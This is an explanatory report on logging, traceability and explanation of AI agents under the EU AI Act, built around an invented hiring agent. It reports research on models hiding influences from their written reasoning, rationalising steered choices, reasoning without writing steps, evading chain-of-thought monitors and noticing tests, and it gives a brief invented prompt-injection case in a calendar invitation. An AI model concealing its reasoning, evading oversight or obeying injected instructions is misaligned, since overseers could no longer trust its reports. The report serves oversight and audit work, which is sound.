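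Who controls the logs depends on how the companies set up the product. If the hiring agent runs on the software company's servers, that company controls the logs. The employer probably also controls any copies it can download. Neither company controls the records kept by the model's maker or the welding register, so neither article requires the companies to keep them. The hiring agent's software should therefore save each request it sends and each response it receives.

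The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with the ten years for technical documentation. In 2033, an authority could read the agent's prompt from 2028 but not be able to find out what the agent did with a particular application. If national law allows applicants to bring discrimination claims after six months, the words "appropriate to the intended purpose" support keeping recruitment logs for longer.

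### One run of the hiring agent

The table shows part of an invented run in which application 37 contains the undated welding certificate. The third column is what *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) calls a bare action log. It records that an action occurred, when it occurred, and whether the system permitted it. The last column shows what a full trace would add.

| Step | What happens | Bare event list | A full trace adds |
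|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recruiter asks for the ten best candidates | 09:02, run started | Recruiter's account, vacancy, full request, job description |
| 2 | The software loads the agent | Nothing | Model version, prompt version, tools, permissions, notes from earlier runs |
| 81 | The agent reads application 37 | 09:06, file opened, permitted | Version of the file, text passed to the model |
| 82 | The model gives a first score | Nothing | 78 out of 100, with marks for each criterion |
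| 83 | The agent searches the welding register | 09:06, search sent, permitted | Name and certificate number in the search |
| 84 | The register responds | 09:06, response received | "Not found" |
| 85 | The model changes the score | Nothing | 71 out of 100, with a written reason |
| 460 | The agent recommends ten candidates | 09:31, list created | Names, scores and reasons; the tenth candidate has 72 |
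| 461 | The recruiter approves | 09:40, approved | Recruiter's account, exact list on the screen, any changes |
| 462–471 | The agent sends the invitations | 09:40, ten emails sent, permitted | Addresses, texts, and the approval behind each email |

The bare list shows that the agent searched the register, that someone approved a list before the emails went out, and that there were ten emails. It does not show what the register returned, which model scored the application, or whether the ten people invited were those on the approved list.

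The full trace contains the answers to all three questions. It also shows that application 37 lost seven points immediately after the failed search and missed the shortlist by one point. If the provider's documentation states that "not found" must not lower a score, the employer has probably found a fault. But the order of events does not prove that the search result caused the change, because the model may have lowered the score for another reason in the same step.

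*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, and concludes that the log should also cover the interaction between the person and the system. For the hiring agent, this could include which applications the recruiter opened before approving the list. Such data would help the employer monitor the agent's use, but the claim that a log without it fails Article 12 goes further than the text, which leaves the choice of events open.

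### When a record can support a legal finding

Janssen proposes a test for whether a record can establish a legally relevant fact. It covers yes-or-no questions about specific events, but not matters such as fairness, which depend on many cases or on a value judgement. A record *E* is enough to answer a question *D* if some procedure *f* applied to the record, *f*(*E*), gives the correct answer in every case the question covers.

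According to Janssen, this is possible only if the record contains a "typing", which assigns the events to legal categories such as "personal data", and the relation on which the answer depends. Such a relation might be that one piece of data came from another or that a person authorised an action. Janssen applies the test to four questions, and the hiring agent can illustrate each.

- Did protected data leave the controlled environment? The bare list shows a search. The employer also needs to know that the search contained personal data and that the register belongs to another organisation.
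- Was a human able to intervene? The list shows an approval at 09:40. It does not show whether the recruiter had the power to stop the run and enough time to use it.
- Did an information barrier hold? Suppose the employer keeps sickness records away from recruitment. The list may show that one agent read those records and that the hiring agent later scored an employee, but not whether data passed between them.
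- Was delegated authority valid when someone used it? The list shows that the system accepted the approval. The employer also needs to know what the recruiter could approve and whether it had already withdrawn that right.

Janssen supports the test with a logical argument. The entry "search sent, permitted" looks the same whether the agent sent an applicant's name or only the title of a welding standard, so no procedure can determine from the entry which one it sent. The argument is sound, but its conclusion follows largely from how little Janssen assumes a bare log contains. Janssen accepts that the test may be trivial if the logs companies already keep contain the missing information.

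Janssen has designed an experiment that could settle this, but had not recruited any participants by July 2026. Three panels of experts would judge the same cases. The first would see only an action log, the second would also see where the data came from, and the third would see both of these and the legal categories. If the first panel answered the questions about relations as well as the third, the test would be wrong or trivial.

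In practice, stored labels may matter less than the test suggests. An auditor who can read a search will recognise a person's name in it without a label, and Janssen allows for information in a "functionally equivalent form". But once the company deletes the content, an auditor can't classify the search without a stored label.

Janssen also argues that a bare log may satisfy Article 12 without showing that effective human oversight was possible under Article 14. This is plausible, but Article 12 requires a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, so a recruitment log with too little detail to reveal any risk to applicants would arguably breach it too. Even a record that passes Janssen's test may be false or incomplete, and it cannot show what happened inside the model when it processed a CV and a search result together.

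### Rules that depend on earlier steps

An agent can break a rule through a series of steps that are each allowed. The hiring agent may create a shortlist and may send emails, but it may not email anyone on the list before the recruiter approves it. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose checking such rules before every action, using the whole run so far. They define a policy *j* as a function:

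`π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]`

- `A` is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its purpose and owner.
- `P_i = (s_1, …, s_i)` is the path so far. Each step consists of a type, an input and an output.
- `s*` is the action the agent proposes to take next. It has a type and an input but no output yet.
- `Σ` is information shared across all the company's agents, such as which of them have read confidential files.

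The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. Kaptein and colleagues' approval policy for high-risk agents returns a probability of 1 if the action affects something outside the system and the path contains no human approval, and 0 otherwise. The policy would block the hiring agent's emails at step 460 and allow them after step 461.

As written, this policy is too weak for the hiring agent because it checks only that the path contains an approval, not what the recruiter approved. If the agent replaced one of the ten names after step 461, the policy would still allow the email. The software company would have to link the approval to the exact list, which is the kind of relation Janssen's test requires.

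A "policy engine" outside the agent combines the results of all policies into one score for each step:

`v_i = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j)`

Kaptein and colleagues describe the combined score as the probability that the action violates at least one policy. That is correct only if the violations are independent. Twenty policies that each give a harmless-looking 0.05 produce a combined score of about 0.64, which could stop a useful action. Kaptein and colleagues recognise that many low scores can add up this way, and recommend first testing new policies without enforcement.

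Depending on the score, the engine lets the action proceed, pauses it for a person or blocks it. The company tries to complete as much useful work as possible across all its agents while keeping the expected total of the tasks' final scores within a risk budget *B*. If the goal were only to limit risk, blocking every task would be the best solution.

The definitions establish that ordinary access control cannot enforce a rule that depends on earlier steps, because it checks only who is acting and what type of action it is. Kaptein and colleagues argue that their system would work in practice but report no experiments. Their example implementation comes from Kyvvu, the company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated. It treats the scores as indicators of severity because nobody has yet compared them with actual violation rates. An agent that can run its own code might bypass the engine.

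Kaptein and colleagues say that the engine's audit log "directly addresses" Article 12. Such a log would be useful evidence because it shows which rules the company applied as well as what the agent did. But the Act does not require a policy engine, and a simpler log can also serve the three purposes.

### Who authorised an action

The emails in the example may all come from an account called "hiring-agent". The mail server then records a valid sender but not the recruiter whose approval allowed the message. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this the attribution gap, where an action has valid credentials but nobody can trace it to a task that a person authorised.

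To close the gap, they propose recording seven pieces of information about every tool call. The record for one of the invitations could look like this.

| Information | Entry for the invitation |
|---|---|
| Chain of authority | Recruiter, employer, hiring agent |
| Operation | Send an email |
| Target | The employer's mail server |
| Inputs | The applicant's address and the text |
| Permitted scope | Invite the ten approved candidates for this vacancy |
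| Time and session | 09:40, during the same run |
| Origin | The recruiter's request, the list from step 460 and the approval from step 461 |

Surapani and colleagues also recommend logging the outcome of each permission check and protecting the log against changes. One method is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, which makes later changes detectable. A hash chain can't show whether an entry was correct when it was written, so if the software recorded the wrong recruiter, the mistake would stay in the log.

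Digital signatures have a similar limit. A signature can prove that someone used the recruiter's key to approve a particular list, but not that the recruiter read it or understood what the agent would do next. Surapani and colleagues conclude that more cryptography cannot prove what the signer intended. They suggest asking a person to approve consequential actions, or formally proving that an action falls within the original instruction.

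A calendar assistant illustrates the method. A user asks it to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a hidden request to send salary data to an outside address. The system refuses to read the salary data or send the email, because the user never delegated either action and the request came from an untrusted text. The log records the refusal and its reason so the user can review them. This is an invented example, not a test of a working system.

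In the wider study, Surapani and colleagues review 89 sources and derive seven requirements for authorising agents. They found good methods for tracing authority within one organisation, but none that reliably traces it across several. They also cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. They infer that, if the survey is representative, accountability is missing in about three-quarters of deployments. That inference is too strong, because the other 72% would include any organisation that can trace actions in most but not all of its environments.

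Surapani and colleagues overstate the law when they write that reconstructing the chain of authority becomes a legal obligation for high-risk agents. Article 12 requires traceability but does not mention authorisation. They are more accurate when they write that the Act prescribes outcomes and not a particular architecture.

### Joining the records of several agents or companies

If the hiring agent passes all certificate checks to a second agent, which queries the register, the software company, the model's maker and the register's operator may each hold part of the record. Matching the parts by time is unreliable because clocks differ and an agent may send several similar queries within a second. It is better to number the run and attach that number to every request, along with the number of the step that started the task. The second agent's record can then refer to "run 5012, step 83".

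The second agent also needs to pass information back to the first. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that it report at least the highest sensitivity level of the data it used and any information barriers it triggered. Otherwise the first agent might treat a summary of confidential files as harmless. How violations by the second agent should count towards the first agent's score remains an open problem.

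A technical link between companies' logs is not enough on its own, because the register's operator may delete its logs after 30 days, refuse to disclose them or use different names for the same events. The software company can use the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires to have the operator store the run number and keep matching records for six months. This works for suppliers the company has chosen in advance. For longer chains, Surapani and colleagues found no established way to combine the logs of several organisations, partly because no single organisation holds them all.

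### Replaying a run

A company can replay a run by displaying the stored inputs and outputs in order, without using the model again. This lets an auditor follow application 37 from step 81 to step 85, but only as far as the trace is complete. The replay cannot show what would have happened if the register had returned "valid".

To find that out, the company has to run the agent again, and the result may differ even with identical inputs. Language models usually select each word partly at random from several likely ones, so the agent might word its search differently or skip it, and every later step may then change too. The register may also have changed since the original run. Using the stored tool results removes that source of variation, but if the agent makes a new query, there is no stored result to return.

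The company also has to restore the original prompt, tool settings, memory and model version. A newer version can show how the current agent would treat the application, but not how the old one did. If the model's maker has withdrawn the old version, the company has only the stored record. A provider that runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can avoid this by keeping a copy of the version it used.

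Repeating the run, as a provider can do when testing before the sale, also helps here. If application 37 reaches the top ten in 9 of 20 runs, the original result depended heavily on chance. This gives the employer reason to doubt that candidates with 71 and 72 points really differ, but it does not show that the rejection was wrong or what caused it.

The rules around the model are easier to reproduce. Kaptein and colleagues require every policy function to be deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same result. If an auditor has the stored path, the proposed action, the shared information and the policy version, they can rerun the check and see why the engine allowed the emails, even if the model would now choose ten different people.

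### Full traces and data protection

A full trace of the hiring agent contains personal data from 200 applications, along with search results, scores and remarks. It may also include data about people who never applied, such as referees or strangers with the same name as an applicant. Kaptein and colleagues note that an audit trail contains the same sensitive data it is supposed to protect.

Article 2(7) of the AI Act (amended text, EUR-Lex) leaves the General Data Protection Regulation unaffected. That regulation requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A company therefore cannot use Article 12 alone to justify recording everything.

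*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), is the most detailed official guidance on agents and personal data among these sources. It gives reasons both for keeping traces and for limiting them. It treats each call to an outside tool as a partial output of the system, which may reveal personal data without the user noticing. When the hiring agent searches the register, it reveals to another organisation that a named person may be applying for a job. Without a record of the search, the employer might never find out about this disclosure.

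According to the AEPD, knowing an agent's chain of steps makes it possible to trace data through its whole life cycle: where it came from, exactly when the agent extracted it, and who changed or used it for what purpose. The agency's guidance therefore recommends traceability and repeatability, among other measures. Iglesias adds in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that the company responsible for the data must design and document these data flows.

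But the AEPD also lists excessive retention as a threat, and its measures for controlling an agent's memory include a selective policy of not logging. Memory and logs serve different purposes, so a company should store them separately. The employer can then delete an applicant's data from the hiring agent's memory when the run ends, and keep the record of the run without letting the agent use it for the next vacancy.

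The same measures can reduce what goes into a log. An agent's model rereads much of the earlier text at each step, so a log that saves the full input every time may contain the same CV hundreds of times. The software can instead save only the new text and refer to the application by number. But if the employer later deletes the application, that number can no longer be used to retrieve its text. A digital fingerprint can still prove that a surviving copy is identical to the original, but it cannot restore the text.

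Kaptein and colleagues suggest dividing the record into two tiers. Auditors could have broad access to times, versions, types of data and approvals, while only a few people could open the CVs, searches and emails to investigate an incident. Surapani and colleagues propose encrypting sensitive fields and limiting access by purpose. Access controls also matter when an applicant requests their own data, because the ranked list contains other people's names and scores.

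A log of every file a recruiter opens would help to show whether they checked the agent's recommendation, but an employer could also use it to measure how fast they work. The AEPD lists profiling of an agent's users as a threat. An employer that needs evidence of oversight could record which applications the recruiter opened before each approval and restrict the use of those records in performance reviews.

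Log retention is the hardest part to reconcile with data protection law. The European Commission's text of Article 26(6) sets a six-month minimum, with an exception that refers in particular to data protection law. But the General Data Protection Regulation sets no fixed period for such logs, so employers have little certainty that they may delete them sooner. Deleting full CVs from the log after 30 days could therefore breach the AI Act. Employers and software companies should decide what to record before the agent's first run, because leaving unnecessary data out of the log is legally safer than deleting it early.

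## Can anyone tell how an agent reached its output?

A full trace of the example run shows that application 37 fell from 78 points to 71 after the failed register search and missed the shortlist by one point. It does not show whether the search result caused the drop. The model's written reasons do not establish the cause either, because experiments show that such reasons often omit something that influenced the answer. A company can learn more by changing one fact, running the agent many times and measuring how the score changes.

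### Record, justification and cause

People use the word "explanation" for three different things, which the table illustrates for application 37.

| What people call an explanation | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A record of what happened | "Score 78, register search, 'not found', score 71" | Compare it with the register's own logs |
| A justification that the model writes | "The applicant's welding certificate could not be confirmed" | Compare it with the CV and the search result |
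| An account of what caused the output | "Without the failed search, the score would probably have been about 76" | Change the search result and run the agent again |

The record and the justification can both be complete and correct without showing what caused the output. Suppose the applicant also took a year of parental leave, and the model lowered the score because of that gap. The record would still contain every step. The justification would still be true, since the register did not list the certificate, and a recruiter would find it sensible. But the recruiter could not tell from either one that an applicant with the same certificate problem and no gap would have kept a higher score.

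A faithful explanation describes what actually caused an output, while a plausible justification only gives reasons that a reader would accept. Language models are good at producing plausible justifications because they learn from human writing, which contains many respectable reasons for turning an applicant down. A faithful explanation may be embarrassing, such as "The score fell because of parental leave", which would show the employer that the agent discriminates.

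### How researchers test written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this text is faithful, researchers usually ask a model a question, then ask it again with an added cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue. Because they added the cue themselves, they know what a faithful account should contain.

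*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) is an influential early study of this kind. Its main results, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), are for two models that are now old. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the cue in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of cue, each pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the answer the cue suggested. The reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases on average, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not do clearly better than smaller ones. The type of cue made a large difference, as the table shows for the five cues made of added text.

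| What the cue tells the model | Share of reasoning that acknowledges it |
|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags list this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The low figure for earlier answers matters for agents with memory. If the hiring agent keeps a note that it ranked someone low for a previous vacancy, the note could lower the new score without appearing in the reasoning. Young's result is a reason to check for this effect, but it doesn't show that the effect occurs in recruitment, because Young tested only exam questions.

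These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more obvious cues, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Within the study, a second method of classifying the same 10,276 cases raised the average from 69.7% to 82.6%. It would therefore be wrong to tell an employer that its agent's reasoning is "70% faithful". In both studies, however, models regularly omitted influences that the researchers knew were there.

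Recruiters usually see the agent's final recommendation and not its reasoning text, and Young's results are worse for final answers. A keyword search found signs of the cue in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young infers that models suppress the information. The omission may instead reflect the questions, which told the model to select one answer and gave it little reason to discuss a cue. In either case, the reasons a recruiter sees on the approval screen may omit something that the reasoning text contains.

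### When the influence comes through a tool

In most earlier tests the cue was part of the user's message, but the hiring agent gets much of its information by opening files, searching registers and reading notes. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared these two routes in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, together with material that revealed the user's preferences. The same text appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. Sometimes it was a plain summary of the preferences, and sometimes it was raw emails, chat messages or browsing history from which the model had to infer them.

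Gema and colleagues then checked whether the answer followed the preference and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to adapt the answer to it. Merely mentioning the preference was not enough. They calculated how often a preference shaped an answer without any such record:

`UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)`

`CFR` is the share of answers that follow the preference, and `VCR` is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision to follow it. `UAR` is the share of all answers that follow the preference without recording that decision in the reasoning. If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 40% of those, `UAR` is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

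All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help, and changed the gap by at most 7 points.

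The study's setup is close to how agents work, but the researchers wrote the tool call themselves and used only one per conversation, so the models never chose what to look up. AI judges classified the texts, and a second judge found higher rates of recorded decisions for every model, although the main comparisons held. The test shows only whether a decision appears in the written reasoning, not whether that reasoning produced the answer.

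An employer might connect the hiring agent to a recruiter's mailbox so that it can arrange interviews. If old emails show that the recruiter likes graduates of one university, the agent could favour those graduates without anyone asking it to. Gema and colleagues' results suggest that written reasoning is least likely to reveal this kind of influence. Preventing the scoring step from accessing the mailbox is more reliable than searching the reasoning for signs of that influence.

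### Reasons that follow the decision

Experiments with planted cues can reveal what a model's written reasoning omits. Other experiments test whether that reasoning leads to the decision at all. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a choice that every agent makes repeatedly, whether to call a tool. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the choice from the activations just before the model wrote its first word of reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the probe scored above 0.9 for both models tested on both sets of questions.

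Prediction alone proves little, because the request often makes the right choice obvious in advance. The researchers therefore also changed the activations while the model ran. They averaged the activations for cases with a tool call (`μ₊`) and without one (`μ₋`), and added a multiple of the difference to the current activations `h`:

`h′ = h + α(μ₊ − μ₋)`

A positive `α` pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative one pushes it away. At the strongest settings, between 11% and 79% of decisions flipped, depending on the model, the questions and the direction of the push. A similar push derived from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions.

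When altering the model's activations flipped a decision, the model often wrote reasons for the new one. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool changed the volume. Without the alteration, the model wrote that it could not play music. With it, the model wrote several sentences concluding that it should set the volume to 100, and then did so. A person reading that text would find a weak argument but no sign that altered activations had caused the decision.

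Both models are small, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and the experiment covers only one yes-or-no choice. The early prediction matched the later decision in only somewhat more than 80% of cases, so the written reasoning may change the outcome in some of the others. The experiment therefore does not show that models always decide first and write their reasoning afterwards.

Another method changes the reasoning text itself. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first step of a GPT-4o agent's reasoning and let the agent continue. The final answer stayed nearly the same in 96% of science questions but only 20% of mathematical ones. These figures deserve little weight because the paper describes an audit of 30 reasoning texts, and the percentages for the separate subjects do not fit so small a total. An unchanged answer also does not prove that the original reasoning had no influence,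 since the agent may have sensibly noticed and corrected the false step, such as a false statement about climate change.

The difference between subjects is still plausible. A model can recall a well-known fact without working it out, whereas a long calculation needs intermediate results. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which also plants errors in reasoning to see what happens, links how much the written reasoning affects the answer to how difficult the task is. This suggests that the hiring agent's written reasoning may matter more when the agent reconciles six conflicting documents than when it first scores an ordinary CV.

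Training can widen the gap between the reasons an agent gives and the actual causes of its output. In an experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model practised arithmetic with hints that were correct 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the model increasingly followed the hints even when they were wrong, and its reasoning seldom mentioned them. A software company that trains its agent on past hiring decisions could create the same problem if, for instance, a postcode happens to predict whom recruiters invited. Other training methods tested in the paper made the use of hints more visible, and one partly prevented the model from relying on wrong hints.

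### Newer models write down less of what they need

The trend is unfavourable for anyone who relies on written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release, tracks how easily an overseer can detect undesirable behaviour. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make detection possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

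One of these properties is a model's need to write down its steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for the models it had tested before was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

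OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, looks for the causes by measuring how well models reason without writing out their steps and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Models that are better at predicting text, a basic measure of progress in training, also reason better without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect substitutes for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

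Neither organisation studied recruitment, and a model that can reason silently does not necessarily do so. But judging one CV against a job description is probably easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem, so the software company cannot assume that its agent had to write down whatever determined the score. A test from 2025 is also weak evidence about a model installed in 2027, so the company should repeat its own tests whenever it changes the model.

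### Changing one fact and running the agent again

A company can test a possible cause without access to the model's activations. In a counterfactual rerun, it changes one fact, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the output changes. For application 37, the failed register search and the year of parental leave are the two possible causes to test.

Suppose the software company restores the original model, prompt and tool settings, and restarts the run from the point just before the agent reads the application. It does this 40 times with the original facts, 40 times with the register returning an "unavailable" message, and 40 times with a CV that shows a year in the same job instead of parental leave. These figures are invented.

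| Version of application 37 | Runs | Average score | Times on the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts | 40 | 71.5 | 18 |
| Register unavailable | 40 | 76.0 | 34 |
| No parental leave | 40 | 72.3 | 21 |

The scores vary by chance even when the facts stay the same. Suppose the standard deviation, a measure of this spread, is 3 points in each group. The uncertainty in the difference between two averages, called the standard error, is then:

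`√(3²/40 + 3²/40) ≈ 0.67`

The failed search lowered the score by 4.5 points on average (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 5.8). It also reduced how often the applicant reached the shortlist, from 85% of the runs without a search result to 45% of the original runs.

Removing the parental leave raised the average score by 0.8 points, with a range from −0.5 to 2.1. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the result does not rule out discrimination, because the range includes a two-point penalty and the applicant missed the shortlist by one point. The company would need about 140 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect.

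An employer would learn almost nothing about the cause of a score from a single rerun. With this much variation, two runs on identical facts would differ by 4.5 points or more about 3 times in 10. If the employer reruns the agent once and gets a higher score, the increase may be due to chance.

The software company changed the result to "unavailable" because its documentation states that a missing register entry must not lower a score, so the fair comparison is with having no information. If it had changed the result to "valid", a higher score might only show that the agent correctly gives credit for a confirmed certificate.

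Counterfactual reruns have further limits:

- They describe how the agent tends to behave. They cannot prove what happened in the original run at 09:06, where chance may have decided.
- They test only the causes that someone thought of. A CV contains hundreds of facts, and the agent adds more through its searches.
- Changing one fact can change others. Removing the leave without filling the year would create an unexplained gap, which may affect the score in its own way.
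- Two causes can hide each other. If the failed search and the leave were each enough to keep the applicant off the list, removing only one would leave the applicant off it, and both would look harmless.
- Reruns cost money. The company can test the score by repeating a few steps, but to see the shortlist it has to repeat nearly 400 more.

To detect discrimination, it makes more sense to test many applications than to investigate one. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 4,000 variants of 100 neutral CVs for Singapore that differed only in signs of ethnicity and gender. They changed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies instead of relying on names, which many employers remove, and the models still favoured signs associated with Chinese and white men. A company that removes only the names from its test CVs could miss this bias.

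Tan and colleagues also found that asking a model for explanations may increase the bias. A request for reasons can change the decision that the reasons are supposed to explain, so the software company should test the agent as customers use it, with written reasons switched on if recruiters see them.

The direction of the bias may differ between models and countries. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) compared equally qualified candidates, but included only Black and white men and women. When models had to choose, women had an advantage over men and Black candidates over white ones, although not all models showed unequal rates. A written justification that cites better qualifications cannot describe what decided such a choice, because the candidates were equally qualified.

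### Tracing an output to a source or a step

A company can also try to trace an output to its sources. The simplest way is to require a source for each written reason, such as a line in the CV or a search result. This catches invented claims, because a recruiter can follow the link and see, for example, that the CV never mentions a degree. But it doesn't show that the cited line influenced the score, because the model may have reached the score first and then found a line that supports it.

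Gema and colleagues tested an instruction that asked models to attribute relevant information to its source. It narrowed the gap in unrecorded influence between user messages and tool results in seven of the 15 models. In the Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mostly because unrecorded influence from the user's message increased, so the change was hardly an improvement.

Other methods look for the step where a run went wrong. *SIRCA* (2026) converts a trace into numbered steps and pairs each tool call with its result. It then starts from negative feedback, such as a user's objection, and uses a language model and fixed rules to find the earlier step responsible. If the recruiter wrote "this applicant trained abroad, so the register would not list the certificate", such a method could point back to step 85, where the model lowered the score.

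That would save an investigator from reading hundreds of steps. But the method looks for the causes of failures, so someone has to notice a failure first, and there may be nobody to object on behalf of the 190 applicants whose files the recruiter never opened. The method's answer also depends partly on another language model's judgement. The company should treat the suspected step as a hypothesis and test it with reruns.

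### Why long runs are harder to explain

Most of the experiments on cues involve one question and one answer. The hiring agent takes several hundred steps, and an early error can affect every later step. Suppose it misreads eight years of experience as three when it first opens an application, and saves "three years" in its notes. Much later, it ranks the applicant low and gives short experience as the reason. That explanation is faithful to the last step, because the note caused the low rank, but the note is wrong. An explanation of the whole run would have to include the misreading.

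*Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that agents can store unsupported reasoning in their memory and carry it into later decisions. It proposes that agents check their beliefs against the available evidence before they act. For the hiring agent, this could mean comparing each note with the original CV before the final ranking.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) finds that agents generally carry out the decisions they state, but fail to draw the right conclusions from their reasoning. For example, the hiring agent might correctly write that the register omits foreign certificates and that the applicant trained in Poland, but still count the missing entry against the applicant. Someone who checks only whether the agent acted on its stated decision would miss this error.

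A good result on single questions is weak evidence that an agent's written reasons are faithful throughout a whole run. If ten steps influenced a result, and the written reason for each had a 90% chance of being faithful, all ten would be faithful only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). This calculation assumes that the chances are independent, and nobody has measured such a rate for hiring agents.

Rerunning an agent is also difficult when its tools draw on data that changes. The company can reuse stored results from the original run, but only while the agent makes the same queries. In the test with the unavailable register, the agent may search the web instead, and the company then has to decide whether to allow a search for which it has no stored result.

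When several agents share the work, each may have only part of the explanation. Suppose a second agent checks the certificates and returns only "not confirmed". Only that agent has the information that the register was the sole source it tried; the hiring agent sets the score without it. Each agent could accurately report its own step, and the recruiter would still not learn that neither had tried to search the Polish register. To test the result properly, the software company would have to restore and rerun both agents, which it may be unable to do if another company operates one of them.

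### Reading a model's internal activity

If written reasoning omits causes, the obvious alternative is to look inside the model, which is the subject of interpretability research. The field originally aimed to break a model down into understandable parts and describe how they produce each output, but a complete account has proved difficult. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from that goal towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

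Anthropic made the change partly out of concern that more of what leads to a model's answers will not appear in its written reasoning. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. As the written reasoning becomes less informative, methods that read activations directly may become more important.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, developed at Anthropic. It uses two copies of the model. One turns a list of activations into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about the activations. The method helped Anthropic find cases in which Claude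 Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested but did not write this down.

The method can also reveal that a model has inferred a user's gender or occupation from context. If it worked equally well on CVs, it might show that the hiring agent's model had inferred an applicant's gender from a CV that never stated it. This would be valuable evidence, but it would not establish discrimination, because a model can contain information without using it for the score. To test whether the model used gender, researchers would have to change the relevant activations, much as Esakkiraja and colleagues did for tool calls, or change the signs of gender in the CV and rerun the agent.

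The descriptions may be wrong, because the training does not directly reward faithful or even understandable text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirm their case studies with other methods. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and use methods that read activations.

Most companies that build agents cannot use these methods on their own, because the methods require the model's activations. These are available for open-weight models, but makers that offer a model only as an online service normally do not share them. The software company could choose an open-weight model for this reason, but it would also need specialists to interpret the results. The employer depends on what the software company can find out.

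### What written reasoning is worth as evidence

Written reasoning is still useful. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that it offers a rare opportunity to detect an intention to misbehave, but warn that the opportunity is fragile and that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read the reasoning did better in practical settings than monitors that were given only the actions, and longer reasoning was usually more informative. Even in Young's study, which is often critical of the models, they acknowledged the planted cue in their reasoning more often than not.

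The decline is also not inevitable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. It improved three models whose reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, and it made other models' reasoning more relevant to their answers. These results come from the method's developers. A company that buys access to a finished model cannot add the training itself, but it can ask the model's maker whether it has done anything similar.

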